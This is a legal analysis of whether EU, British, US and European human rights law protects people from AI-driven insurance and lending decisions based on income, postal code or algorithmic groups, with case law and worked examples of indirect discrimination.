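# Income, Postal Code and Non-Discrimination Law: Does the Law Reach Unfair AI Decisions Based on Unprotected Traits?

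## How can an AI system treat people unfairly without using a protected characteristic?

Non-discrimination law forbids employers, shops, insurers and public bodies from treating people worse because of certain traits. Most of these laws list the traits they protect. In the European Union, four directives (laws that every member state must put into its national law) together name six: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The directives cover all six in the workplace, but only gender and ethnic origin when someone buys goods or services, including insurance (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, 2024), though many member states go further.

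Income, debt and address are not on the list of protected characteristics. Yet companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide whom to lend to or what to charge often rely on such data, and on combinations of data that have no name. These decisions can disadvantage a person even if nobody looked at her ethnicity or gender.

### From past records to a decision

Most of the systems at issue use machine learning, which finds correlations in data and uses them to make predictions. A bank, for example, must first decide what to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. That choice can itself put some people at a disadvantage. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer that wants software to find "good" employees and defines good as rarely late. If poorer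 people live further from work and get stuck in traffic, that definition counts against them before the employer collects any data.

The bank then gathers files on past borrowers, each containing facts about the borrower and a label, repaid or not repaid. Software searches for facts that correlate with the label to produce a predictive model. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) gives a simplified example in which somebody with characteristics E, F, G and H has a 5% chance of not repaying. When a new customer applies, the bank enters her characteristics into the model and gets a probability back. The bank's chosen rule turns this probability into a loan, a refusal or a higher interest rate. A member of staff may review it first.

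Insurers did much the same long before AI. *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024) describes how an insurer puts each customer in a risk pool with others who share her characteristics, then sets her premium based on how often and how expensively people in that pool have claimed. Someone with a light car pays little, but an elderly person with a light car pays more because older drivers have had more accidents. The pools may contain different proportions of women or of people from an ethnic minority. An insurer can merge pools to even this out, but *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) shows that premiums can then match each customer's own risk less closely.

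A company can use this procedure without knowing why a characteristic correlates with late payment or burglary, as long as the correlation is stable. With machine learning, nobody at the company needs to think of the characteristic beforehand, because the software can pick it out.

### The legal terms

Differentiation here means treating people differently, whether or not the treatment is unlawful or unfair. For example, a hospital differentiates when it hires only surgeons with a medical diploma, which is uncontroversial. The law forbids disadvantaging people based on protected characteristics, also called protected grounds, such as ethnicity or gender.

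Direct discrimination, close to what American lawyers call "disparate treatment", is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, as when a firm declares that it will not recruit people of a certain ethnicity. Indirect discrimination, close to the American "disparate impact", arises from a rule that looks neutral. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, such a rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the organisation can justify it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intention does not matter, so it is no defence for a company to prove that it did not know what its software was doing.

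A proxy is a trait that stands in for another because the two are correlated. Where one ethnic group makes up most of a neighbourhood, postal code can serve as a proxy for ethnicity. A company might use such a proxy on purpose to hide its prejudice, although Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that accidental discrimination is probably more common.

### A premium that follows burglaries

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a home insurer that charges more in some postal codes because its past claims show more burglaries there. Those areas are also poor, so poor people pay more on average for the same cover, although the insurer never asked what anyone earned. This can happen without any prejudice, even when the data are correct and the prediction is accurate.

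Many non-discrimination statutes do not cover financial status, so this premium falls outside them unless it also disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. The legal position has changed little since 2020. In slides for a training course in April 2026, *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, Zuiderveen Borgesius still listed the lack of protection for poor people among the law's weak points.

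Whether the premium is unfair is a separate question. The 2020 article accepts that insurance needs some differentiation by risk, and that it is to some extent fair for high-risk customers to pay more. The public seems less accepting. In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) asked 999 Dutch adults about almost exactly this case, and they rated its fairness at about 1.8 on average, on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. However, the question told respondents outright that poorer people would pay more, and the same respondents disliked nearly every pricing factor, including postal code. The survey therefore shows that people object to the practice, but not how much of the objection is about poverty.

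### The electricity deposit

It is unclear whether the problem with the burglary premium is poverty or ethnicity, since the two so often go together. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use a thought experiment to separate them. An electricity company analyses five years of unpaid bills and finds that people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987 have a poor payment record. Of this group, 5% disappeared owing an average of €1,000. The company now demands a €1,000 deposit from every new customer who fits this profile. Their neighbours who drive other cars or were born in other years pay a €100 deposit.

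The case comes in two versions. In what may be called the skewed version, 90% of the people who fit the description have dark skin, while 95% of those who pay the low deposit are white. The company does not know this. In the mirror version, the group has the same ethnic mix and the same share of women as the country as a whole, so that fitting the description reveals nothing about a person's ethnicity or gender. (The authors also give the group the age profile of the whole country, which cannot be right for people born within seven years of one another. They call the hypothetical far-fetched themselves, and it works well enough for the other traits.)

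The evidence, the deposit and the company's motives are the same in both versions, but the law treats them differently. In the skewed version, the deposit rule looks neutral but puts people of one ethnicity at a clear disadvantage, so the company has to justify it. It might struggle to, because a 5% chance of losing €1,000 is an expected loss of €50 per customer, and the deposit is twenty times that. In the mirror version, the deposit is just as disproportionate to the expected loss, but no one can invoke the rule on ethnic discrimination, so the company does not have to justify the deposit under that rule.

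### What can be unfair when no protected group loses out

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius name three ways in which the deposit could still be unfair, or at least controversial, in the mirror version. They stress that this depends on the circumstances and that they do not mean to condemn every such practice.

The deposit may deepen inequality. If most people in the mirror group are poor and most people outside it are fairly well off, those who already struggle must pay €1,000 and the others €100. A bank that uses the same pattern might also charge the first group a higher interest rate. Pricing has had a similar effect in practice. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that an American online store charged more in the countryside than in big cities, because city customers could easily walk to a competitor. City dwellers in the United States are richer on average, so richer customers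 tended to get the lower prices. The burglary premium is risk-based pricing, in which the price depends on what a customer will probably cost the seller. The store's prices were closer to personalised pricing, in which the price depends on what the seller thinks a customer will pay. Both can make poor people pay more, but only the insurer can argue that the higher price covers a cost.

The criteria may also seem irrelevant, as in the standard example, which is Dutch. In 2015 the consumer organisation Consumentenbond found that a man in The Hague paid €105 more for car insurance than his neighbour did for the same policy. He lived at number 83A and the neighbour at number 83, according to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015). Of 31 insurers it compared in the province of Utrecht, 17 used postal codes and three even used the letter after the house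 number. One of the three, SNS Reaal, declined to give its reasons, citing competition.

Outsiders have had to guess at the reason. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the insurers found a correlation between accidents and addresses with a letter in the house number. Marvin van Bekkum, who wrote his doctoral thesis on insurers' use of AI, suggests in Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair* that house numbers may track income or crime in a neighbourhood. A very high number, for instance, may point to a block of flats. If he is right, the letter was a rough measure of the kind of place somebody lives in, and the example belongs partly under inequality.

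A good explanation might not help the insurer much. Van Bekkum and colleagues imagine that cars of a certain colour have more accidents because they blend in with the houses of certain cities in certain light. Even though the colour contributes to accidents in this example, a customer who enters it and sees the premium rise will still find that absurd. Respondents to the 2025 survey rated house numbers the least logical of all the pricing factors. As one would expect, how logical they found a factor correlated strongly with how fair they found it, though some of that correlation may come from asking the same people both questions about the same examples.

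Finally, the prediction may be wrong about the person it affects. Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2020 article describes a hypothetical model that predicts late payment from address. In postal code 10017, four out of five residents pay their bills late. A firm that refuses loans to the whole postal code also refuses the 20% who pay on time. The electricity deposit is worse, since 95% of the group will never miss a payment. That includes Alice, who has never missed one but must still pay €1,000.

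This complaint needs narrowing, because every prediction from group data gets some individuals wrong, and so does a loan officer's rule of thumb. A homeowner whose house isn't burgled all year has not shown that the premium was a mistake, because it paid for cover against a risk. Alice has a stronger complaint, because the company judged her by her car and birth year when her own payment record bears directly on whether she will pay.

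Outside the thought experiment, the two versions overlap, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note. In many countries financial status correlates with skin colour, and people with an immigrant background are often poorer than others, so a practice that makes poor people pay more will often make an ethnic minority pay more too. Wrong predictions are also linked to ethnicity. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom they quote, points out that there is always proportionately less data about a minority, so models tend to be worse at predicting what its members will do.

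Pricing by postal code can disadvantage an ethnic group even when income does not explain the difference. The Princeton Review, an American test-preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for an online course, depending on the customer's ZIP code. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2015 that Asians were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price, and that the gap remained for Asians in lower-income neighbourhoods.

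Where income and ethnicity overlap, non-discrimination law can reach many income-based practices, but someone must prove the ethnic disadvantage, and customers seldom have the figures to do so. The law also protects poor people only incidentally. If a court strikes down a higher burglary insurance premium for poor districts because it falls mainly on an ethnic minority, poor neighbours from the majority benefit too. In a town where rich and poor districts have the same ethnic mix, the same premium would stand.

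### Poverty and groups that only a model picks out

"Unprotected traits" covers two different things. One is economic status, meaning a person's income, wealth, debts or reliance on benefits. It was known long before AI that poor people fare badly in the market, and the sociologist David Caplovitz published *The Poor Pay More* in 1963. People generally know that they are poor, and so do their banks and landlords. Some legislators have already acted on this problem. French law, for example, names economic vulnerability as a protected ground.

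An AI system can also treat people unfairly as members of an algorithmic group, a set of people whom a model treats alike because of correlated data but who share no recognised social identity. One example is drivers of the same car model who were born in certain years and live in one postal code. Another is users of a particular web browser, if an online store finds that they care less about prices and charges them extra. The members do not know that they belong to a group, and the group has no history of being looked down on. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that such groups still deserve protection.

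Lawmakers can add income to a list of protected characteristics, but they cannot list an algorithmic group that no one has noticed yet and that may be gone once the company retrains its model. Van Bekkum takes this as a reason to doubt the value of longer lists in general. The Dutch House of Representatives has looked into protecting characteristics such as income, and he calls that treating the symptoms, because the algorithm will always use other characteristics instead. He is surely right about algorithmic groups, but his point is weaker for income if the ban also covers indirect discrimination. An insurer that replaced income with a substitute would still be putting poor people at a disadvantage and would have to justify it, just as it must now when its use of postal codes disadvantages an ethnic minority.

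An AI system can disadvantage poor people without its user knowing. Van Bekkum and colleagues describe an insurer whose software finds that people with a complicated set of characteristics have reliably higher claims. The insurer raises their premiums without understanding the pattern or realising that these people are, on average, poor. They could make the familiar complaint that the pricing disadvantages poor people, but they would first have to discover that their group is poor on average, which even the insurer does not know.

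## Are income, wealth and address protected characteristics?

The main non-discrimination statutes that insurers, lenders and landlords must follow in the European Union, Great Britain and the United States do not list income, wealth or address as protected characteristics, although some national and local laws do name economic status. These statutes mostly have a closed list, which courts cannot add to. Human rights instruments tend to have a semi-closed list, which names characteristics as examples and lets courts add comparable ones. The two most important in Europe name both "property" and "social origin", so they come much closer to covering poverty. However, people can use them mainly against governments, so someone disadvantaged by a benefits agency's algorithm can invoke a wider list than someone disadvantaged by an insurer's.

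### What the EU directives cover

The burglary premium is the price of a service, and for services the EU directives protect only gender and ethnic origin. The Employment Equality Directive covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in working life and vocational training, so an insurer that charged Muslims more for home insurance would not breach it, although many national statutes would forbid this. EU law also protects ethnic origin more broadly than gender. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain that the Racial Equality Directive covers the whole welfare system, whereas the gender directives cover only social security. Gerards and Xenidis (2021), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission, criticise the gender directive on goods and services for making exceptions for media, advertising and education.

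Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the directives' ban on direct discrimination does not apply when an insurer sets its premium by postal code. Their other example, a foreign-sounding surname, is more debatable because a surname can be hard to separate from ethnic origin.

The law treats listed traits very differently from unlisted ones. An insurer that set premiums by ethnic origin could not defend itself by proving that its statistics were right. The Racial Equality Directive allows direct differentiation by ethnicity only when a job genuinely requires it or when a measure makes up for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. But an insurer that sets premiums by postal code needs a defence only if the rule indirectly disadvantages a listed group.

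The list is hard to lengthen because it follows the EU's founding treaties. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the national governments in the Council act against discrimination based on the same six traits, but only if they agree unanimously and the European Parliament consents. Gerards and Xenidis describe the list in Article 19 as exhaustive. To protect income or address generally, the EU would have to use another treaty power or amend the treaties, which requires ratification by every member state.

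The EU's Court of Justice has refused to add traits to the directives. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a catering company had dismissed Sonia Chacón Navas after she had been off sick for several months. A Madrid court asked whether the Employment Equality Directive protected her, either because sickness counted as a disability or because judges could treat it as a ground of its own. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that a disability had to be a limitation that would probably last for a long time, and that the legislature had deliberately chosen the word "disability" over "sickness". The judges accepted that EU law contains a general principle of non-discrimination, but they would not use it to extend the directive by analogy beyond the traits it lists.

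In *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court of Justice again refused to extend the list of protected grounds. Karsten Kaltoft had worked as a childminder for the Danish municipality of Billund for about fifteen years, and he believed it had dismissed him for being obese. The municipality said there were fewer children to look after. The Court held that EU law has no general principle against discrimination on the ground of obesity.

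Under both judgments, claimants can only argue that their situation falls under a trait on the list. A long illness can be a disability, and so can obesity if it hinders somebody's working life over a long period. Poverty is not close to any of the six listed traits, so a poor customer's only option is an indirect claim based on ethnicity.

### The equal treatment directive that stalled

In July 2008 the Commission proposed the horizontal equal treatment directive to close part of the gap in goods and services. It would have extended protection on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing. The Council never reached the necessary unanimity. In its 2025 work programme, published that February, the Commission listed the proposal among those it intended to withdraw because it foresaw no agreement.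 In 2021, Gerards and Xenidis had called the gap "massive", given how widely sellers use algorithms to profile customers.

The failure had little direct effect on poor people, because the proposal covered only the traits in Article 19, which do not include economic status. But it suggests that an EU-wide rule on economic status is unlikely, since the governments could not agree in more than sixteen years on protecting disabled and older customers, a cause with far more established support.

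### British and American statutes

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, lists nine protected characteristics. Six correspond to the traits in the EU directives: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, and religion or belief. The other three are pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment, and being married or in a civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. For services, the Act covers more characteristics than the EU directives, although it leaves out marriage and civil partnership and protects only adults against age discrimination. Income and address are not on the list, and judges cannot add to it. Section 1 requires certain public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage when they take strategic decisions, but nobody can sue an insurer on that basis. The burglary premium is therefore lawful under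 the Act unless it indirectly disadvantages one of the listed groups.

The United States has a separate federal anti-discrimination statute for almost every field. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other parts of the Act forbid discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in hotels and restaurants, and by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 now protects the five Title VII traits, plus disability and having children in the household. Other statutes protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over.

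Among the main federal anti-discrimination statutes, only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 comes close to protecting economic status. It bars lenders from treating an applicant worse because her income comes from public assistance. The Act protects the source of her income, not the amount, so a lender may still reject her if her benefits are too low to cover the repayments.

The Fair Housing Act is the most promising of these for challenging the burglary premium, because several federal appeals courts have applied it to home insurance. A customer would still have to connect the premium to one of the Act's seven protected traits, which don't include living in a poor postal code.

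### Why wealth is not a suspect class in the United States

Claimants in the United States have also relied on the Constitution. The Equal Protection Clause forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, but it doesn't list protected traits. Courts have developed something like a list by treating certain classifications, such as race, as "suspect". A state can use a suspect classification only if it passes a very strict test. Courts uphold almost any other classification if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose.

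In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court had to decide whether wealth was a suspect classification. Texas paid for its schools partly from local property taxes, so a district with expensive houses could raise more money at a lower rate. In the school year the Court examined, Edgewood, a poor and largely Mexican-American district of San Antonio, raised $26 per pupil from its own taxes. Alamo Heights, a wealthy district nearby, raised $333 at a lower tax rate. State and federal money narrowed the gap, bringing the totals to $356 and $594 per pupil. A lower court had found this funding system unconstitutional, partly because it considered wealth a suspect classification. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

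Justice Powell wrote for the majority that nobody had properly identified the people who lost out. Poor families did not necessarily live in poor districts, and research from Connecticut suggested that many lived near shops and factories, which bring in a lot of property tax. The Court had ruled for poor people in earlier cases, such as defendants who could not afford the trial transcript they needed for an appeal. But those people had been completely unable to pay and had lost a benefit altogether, whereas children in Edgewood still went to school. Powell described residents of poorer districts as a "large, diverse, and amorphous class", with no history of deliberate unequal treatment and no unusual lack of political power. The majority also held that the Constitution does not make education a fundamental right. Texas therefore needed only a rational basis for its funding system, and local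 control over schools was enough.

*Rodriguez* concerned people living in districts with little taxable property, who are not necessarily poor. The Court was more direct in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), saying that poverty alone is not a suspect classification. But *Rodriguez* is more instructive for rules about address. A postal code includes both well-off and poor residents, so a claimant would face the same objection as in *Rodriguez*, that the group is not clearly defined.

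The clause would not help against the burglary premium in any case, because it applies to governments, not private insurers. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues contrast this with Europe, where human rights have some influence on relations between private parties. If a state ran its own insurance scheme and charged the same premium, its burglary figures would easily provide a rational basis for the charge.

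### Property, social origin and "other status" in the European Convention

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" those it lists, which include sex, race, language, religion, "social origin" and "property". The list ends with "or other status". The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules on complaints.

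"Property" seems the obvious ground for wealth discrimination, and the court has used it that way at least once. *Chassagnou and Others v. France* (1999) concerned a French law that made owners of small plots hand over the hunting rights on their land to a local association but let owners of large plots refuse. The court found discrimination on the ground of property. Because the case compared people who owned more land with people who owned less, it does not settle whether "property" also protects somebody who rents a flat and lives on benefits. "Social origin" is no better a fit for that person, since it most naturally refers to the class a person was born into.

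The remaining possibility is "other status", which does not cover every distinction. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the listed traits work as examples, and that the court reads the phrase in line with them. The court registry's *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) lists age, sexual orientation, health and disability, parental and marital status, immigration status and employment-related status under this heading. It also has a category for situations that fall outside "other status", but no separate heading for poverty.

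The leading judgment on address is the European Court of Human Rights' *Carson and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2010). The United Kingdom raised state pensions each year to keep up with prices, but pensioners who had moved abroad got the increases only if their new country had an agreement with the UK on the matter. Thirteen pensioners who were denied the increases complained. One of them, Annette Carson, lived in South Africa, and within five years her pension had fallen 28% behind that of a comparable pensioner in the UK.

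In *Carson*, the court held that place of residence is an aspect of personal status. It rejected the government's argument that Article 14 did not apply because where you live is a choice and not an inherent personal characteristic. The court looks for a personal characteristic that distinguishes people or groups from one another, and it gives "other status" a wide meaning. It contrasted *Carson* with earlier cases in which people were treated differently because different laws applied in different parts of one country. In those cases, it said, the difference came from geography and not from anything personal, whereas in *Carson* a single set of pension rules treated people differently according to where they lived.

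The pensioners lost anyway, by eleven votes to six. To win under Article 14, a person must show that the state treated her differently from people in a relevantly similar situation. The majority thought the situation of pensioners abroad was not similar enough. The pension system served people living in the UK, and prices, taxes, growth and exchange rates differed from country to country. The contributions that the thirteen had paid did not change this, because that money helped fund the whole system of social security and health care.

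The six dissenters found it contradictory for the majority to accept residence as a prohibited ground and then use it as the main reason the two groups could not be compared. They have a point, and it matters beyond pensions, because differences in address nearly always come with differences in risk, cost and income. If those differences are enough to make two groups incomparable, a complaint about address can fail before the government has to justify anything.

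### An income condition for housing

The clearest case about income is *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017), in which the court did not decide whether poverty is a protected ground. A Dutch law in force since 2006 lets cities designate struggling districts where newcomers need a housing permit. In Rotterdam, applicants who had lived in the region for less than six years needed income from work or a similar source to get one, and social assistance did not count. Ms Garib, a single mother of two who lived on benefits, was already renting in one of these districts, Tarwewijk. Her landlord asked her to leave and offered her another flat a few doors away, but the city refused her a permit for it.

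She complained that this violated her freedom to choose her residence, which a protocol to the Convention protects. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, ruled against her by twelve votes to five. It accepted that the rule restricted her freedom, but it gave the Dutch legislature wide discretion in social and economic policy. The law also had safeguards. Each designation lasted at most four years, and the city had to show that enough other housing was available. Officials could make exceptions in cases of hardship, and did so for about 3% of the permits for privately rented homes.

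The Grand Chamber did not examine her discrimination claim under Article 14 because she first raised it there, which the court held was too late. She had relied on a different treaty's ban on discrimination in the Dutch courts. The Grand Chamber therefore did not decide whether an income condition differentiates by "property", "social origin" or "other status", or whether the condition could be justified under Article 14.

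David and Ganty (2017) call this a missed opportunity and accuse the majority of cherry-picking. A University of Amsterdam study had found that the designated districts developed worse than the rest of Rotterdam, although it did not show that the law was the cause. The court set the study aside because it came after the decision about Ms Garib. Yet the court took other towns' later adoption of similar measures as a sign that the authorities considered them effective. David and Ganty worked on a written submission in the case that urged the court to examine discrimination, so they are not neutral, but the judgment supports them on this point.

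Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by Judge Vehabović, would have addressed the question. In his dissent, he argued that the Dutch policy confused poverty with disorder, and he noted that the Dutch Equal Treatment Commission had found indirect discrimination against immigrants of non-European descent and against working mothers. Even the Commission's finding therefore rested on ethnicity and gender rather than income.

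The European Court of Human Rights has since followed *Garib* in *Haddaouchi v. the Netherlands*, where another woman complained about a refused permit and pointed to the shortage of affordable rented housing in the region. The court unanimously declared her complaint manifestly ill-founded because it could not distinguish her case from Ms Garib's. It could also have discussed poverty in *Lăcătuş v. Switzerland* (2021), about a destitute woman whom Geneva had fined for begging and then detained for five days when she could not pay. The court found a violation of her right to private life but saw no need to examine discrimination.

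### How strictly the Strasbourg court looks

Even if the court recognised poverty as a status, a claimant would still have to overcome the government's justification, and how hard that is depends on the ground. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that the court demands very weighty reasons for differentiation by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation. For general measures of economic or social strategy, it usually respects the legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

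Graham and Sandner (2026), in *DA and RA v the United Kingdom*, trace this test to a 1986 judgment and argue that it is weighted in favour of the state. Applicants have to show a particularly serious intrusion into their rights. The judgment that prompted their article concerned a British cap on the total benefits a household could receive. Parents were exempt if they worked enough hours, which meant 16 a week for a lone parent. Lone parents of children under two found it especially hard to work these hours because they were not entitled to free childcare. In March 2026 the European Court of Human Rights, in *D.A. and R.A. v. the United Kingdom* (2026), unanimously found no discrimination. According to Cornwell, in *Strasbourg Court judgment on Article 14 ECHR and proportionality*, the main issue was whether the government could justify the cap.

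The two applicants, a mother and her small child, complained as a lone parent and the child of a lone parent, not as poor people, although the cap only affects households that depend on benefits. The judgment therefore does not settle whether poverty is a status, and the outcome suggests that establishing that it is would not help a claimant much.

In *Carson*, the European Court of Human Rights said that a workable welfare system may need broad categories, and it declined to weigh the hardship of individual pensioners. A government that sorts benefit recipients with a statistical model would probably cite this reasoning. The argument might not succeed, because the pension rules in *Carson* were public and simple enough for anyone to see which group they were in, which may not be true of a statistical model.

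### Taking the burglary premium to Strasbourg

The customer who pays more because of her postal code would face several obstacles before the Strasbourg court considered whether the higher price was justified. She cannot sue the insurer there, because only states can be defendants. She would have to sue in her own country first, lose in every available domestic court, and then complain that the state had failed to protect her. The Strasbourg court accepts that states sometimes have a duty to protect people against companies. But it has declined to develop a general theory of how far the Convention applies between private parties, so it is difficult to predict when such a duty exists.

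She would also need to rely on a second Convention right. According to the registry's guide, Article 14 forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights and freedoms. The state need not have violated the other right, but the facts must fall within that right's scope. State pensions qualify because a pension that the law grants counts as property. Many other things qualify too, from parental leave to tax relief. The price of a private insurance policy fits much less naturally, though she could try to link it to the right to respect for her home.

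A separate treaty, Protocol No. 12, removes this requirement in part by forbidding discrimination in the enjoyment of "any right set forth by law". It has the same list of grounds as Article 14. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius counted only twenty countries that had ratified it as of October 2020, including the Netherlands but not the United Kingdom. The protocol would help little with the burglary premium, since national law seldom gives anyone a right to insurance at a particular price.

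Her prospects are better on status. The insurer applies one set of pricing rules to the whole country and treats customers differently by address, which resembles the pension rules in *Carson* more than it resembles regional legislation. The court has not decided whether a postal code is as personal as a country of residence, but the reasoning in *Carson* applies fairly well to both. She would very likely still lose on other grounds. The government would argue that a household in a district with many burglaries is not in a comparable situation to one in a quiet district, and *Carson* is good support for that argument. Even if she established comparability, the court would probably treat the decision to let insurers price by risk as economic policy and apply the lenient test.

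If a public body used the same map of burglaries to set a compulsory charge on residents, the first two obstacles would largely disappear, because the state itself would be treating people differently and compulsory charges interfere with property. Comparability and lenient review would remain obstacles.

### The EU Charter

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union has been binding since 2009. Article 21 forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, including "ethnic or social origin", "property" and "birth". It also lists several traits that the older Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not, including disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features, but it does not explicitly list economic status.

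Article 21 of the Charter lists "property" as a protected ground, which the directives do not, but the Charter binds only the EU's own institutions and member states when they implement EU law. It also gives the EU no new powers, so the Council cannot use Article 21 as the basis for a directive on poverty. In *Kaltoft*, the Court of Justice found that the dismissal of a Danish childminder because of his weight fell outside EU law, so the Charter did not apply.

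Article 21 of the Charter can sometimes bind private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman without a religious affiliation had applied for a job with a German church organisation, and the Court of Justice held that she could rely directly on the article's ban on religious discrimination. But a directive already protected her against religious discrimination in employment, whereas no such directive protects a customer who objects to an insurance premium based on postal code.

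The Charter has affected insurance pricing where the Court of Justice could apply it to EU legislation. The gender directive on goods and services originally let member states allow different premiums for men and women if statistics supported them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck out that exception because it conflicted with the Charter, and insurers had to stop using sex to set individual premiums. The Court could do this because the exception was part of EU legislation. No EU rule specifies when insurers may use postal codes, so there is no comparable provision to strike out. Lawmakers can also apply Article 21's grounds to a particular field, as they did for lenders in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, but that directive does not cover home insurance.

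The full text of Article 20 is "Everyone is equal before the law." It names no traits, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call it a fully open provision, under which a court could in theory examine differentiation by type of car as readily as by ethnicity. It would therefore cover the version of the electricity deposit example in which the profile reveals nothing about anyone's ethnicity or gender. A court would then ask whether the situations are comparable and whether there is an objective reason for treating them differently.

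Courts do apply the general principle of equal treatment, often in cases brought by companies. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steel producer complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel plants but left out the chemical and aluminium industries. The Court of Justice applied the principle without requiring anyone to show that being a steel producer is a protected characteristic. It agreed that the industries were in a comparable position, but accepted the difference in treatment because the EU could reasonably introduce such a new and complex scheme step by step.

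Even under an open clause, courts scrutinize differentiation by ethnicity or gender more strictly than differentiation by steel production, so the listed traits still matter when courts assess justification. Article 20 also has the same limited reach as the rest of the Charter. A resident could invoke it if an EU institution or a national authority applying EU law used the burglary map. Against a private insurer, she would have to show that EU law governs the premium and that Article 20 binds the company, and neither is likely.

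### National constitutions

Constitutions vary as much as the European instruments do. *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* (Custers, 2023) compares English translations of the equality provisions in all 27 EU member states' constitutions. Custers counted 13 with an exhaustive list of protected traits and 14 without one, including Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg, whose provisions name no traits. About half of the 27 mention wealth or social status.

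Some of the classifications are questionable. Custers puts Poland among the countries with exhaustive lists, although Article 32 of its constitution bans discrimination "for any reason whatsoever". He also writes that selecting people by wealth or social status is perfectly legal in countries whose constitutions do not mention those traits, unless other legislation forbids it. That goes too far for countries with an open list, where a court could add wealth, at least in cases against the state. Conversely, a constitution that names wealth may still leave an insurer free to charge more in poor districts because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out, constitutional equality clauses mostly govern the relation between citizens and the state.

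| Instrument | Type of list | Is economic status covered? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU equality directives | Closed | No | Member states, and companies through national law |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Closed | No | Companies and public bodies |
| Main US federal civil rights statutes | Closed | No, except that lenders may not penalise income from public assistance | Depends on the statute: employers, landlords, lenders, recipients of federal money |
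| US Equal Protection Clause | No list, but stricter review of suspect classes | Only under the lenient rational-basis test | States and their public bodies |
| Article 14 of the European Convention | Semi-closed | Partly: names "property" and "social origin"; residence counts as a status; poverty undecided | The 46 member states; companies only indirectly |
| Protocol No. 12 to the Convention | Semi-closed | Same grounds as Article 14 | States that have ratified it; companies only indirectly |
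| Article 21 of the EU Charter | Semi-closed | Partly: names "property" and "social origin" | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law; companies in some cases |
| Article 20 of the EU Charter | Open, no grounds | In principle, like any other distinction | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |

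## When is a rule about income or address indirect discrimination?

When someone is refused or charged more because of her postal code or income, her only realistic claim under the EU directives or Britain's Equality Act is usually indirect discrimination against a listed group, such as an ethnic minority, and her poverty is not part of that claim.

The Court of Justice developed this kind of claim in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), where a German department store had largely kept part-time workers out of its pension scheme. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023), if far more women than men worked part-time, the exclusion was sex discrimination unless the store could explain it by objective factors unrelated to sex. Part-time work was not a protected characteristic in EU law, just as income and address are not today.

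### Refusing everyone in postal code A

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a lender, 2,000 of them from postal code A. The lender refuses everyone in A and accepts everyone else. Members of an ethnic minority make up 60% of the applicants in A and 15% of those elsewhere, or 1,200 people in each group. The lender therefore refuses 1,200 of its 2,400 minority applicants (50%) and 800 of its 7,600 other applicants (10.5%).

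If the minority is instead spread evenly, making up 24% of applicants both in A and elsewhere, the lender refuses 480 of the 2,400 minority applicants and 1,520 of the 7,600 others. That is 20% of each group, so a claim based on ethnicity fails, even if everyone in A is poor and everyone elsewhere is well off. The table adds a case in between.

| Minority share of applicants in A | Minority share elsewhere | Minority applicants refused | Other applicants refused |
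|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 25% | 18.4% |
| 24% | 24% | 20% | 20% |

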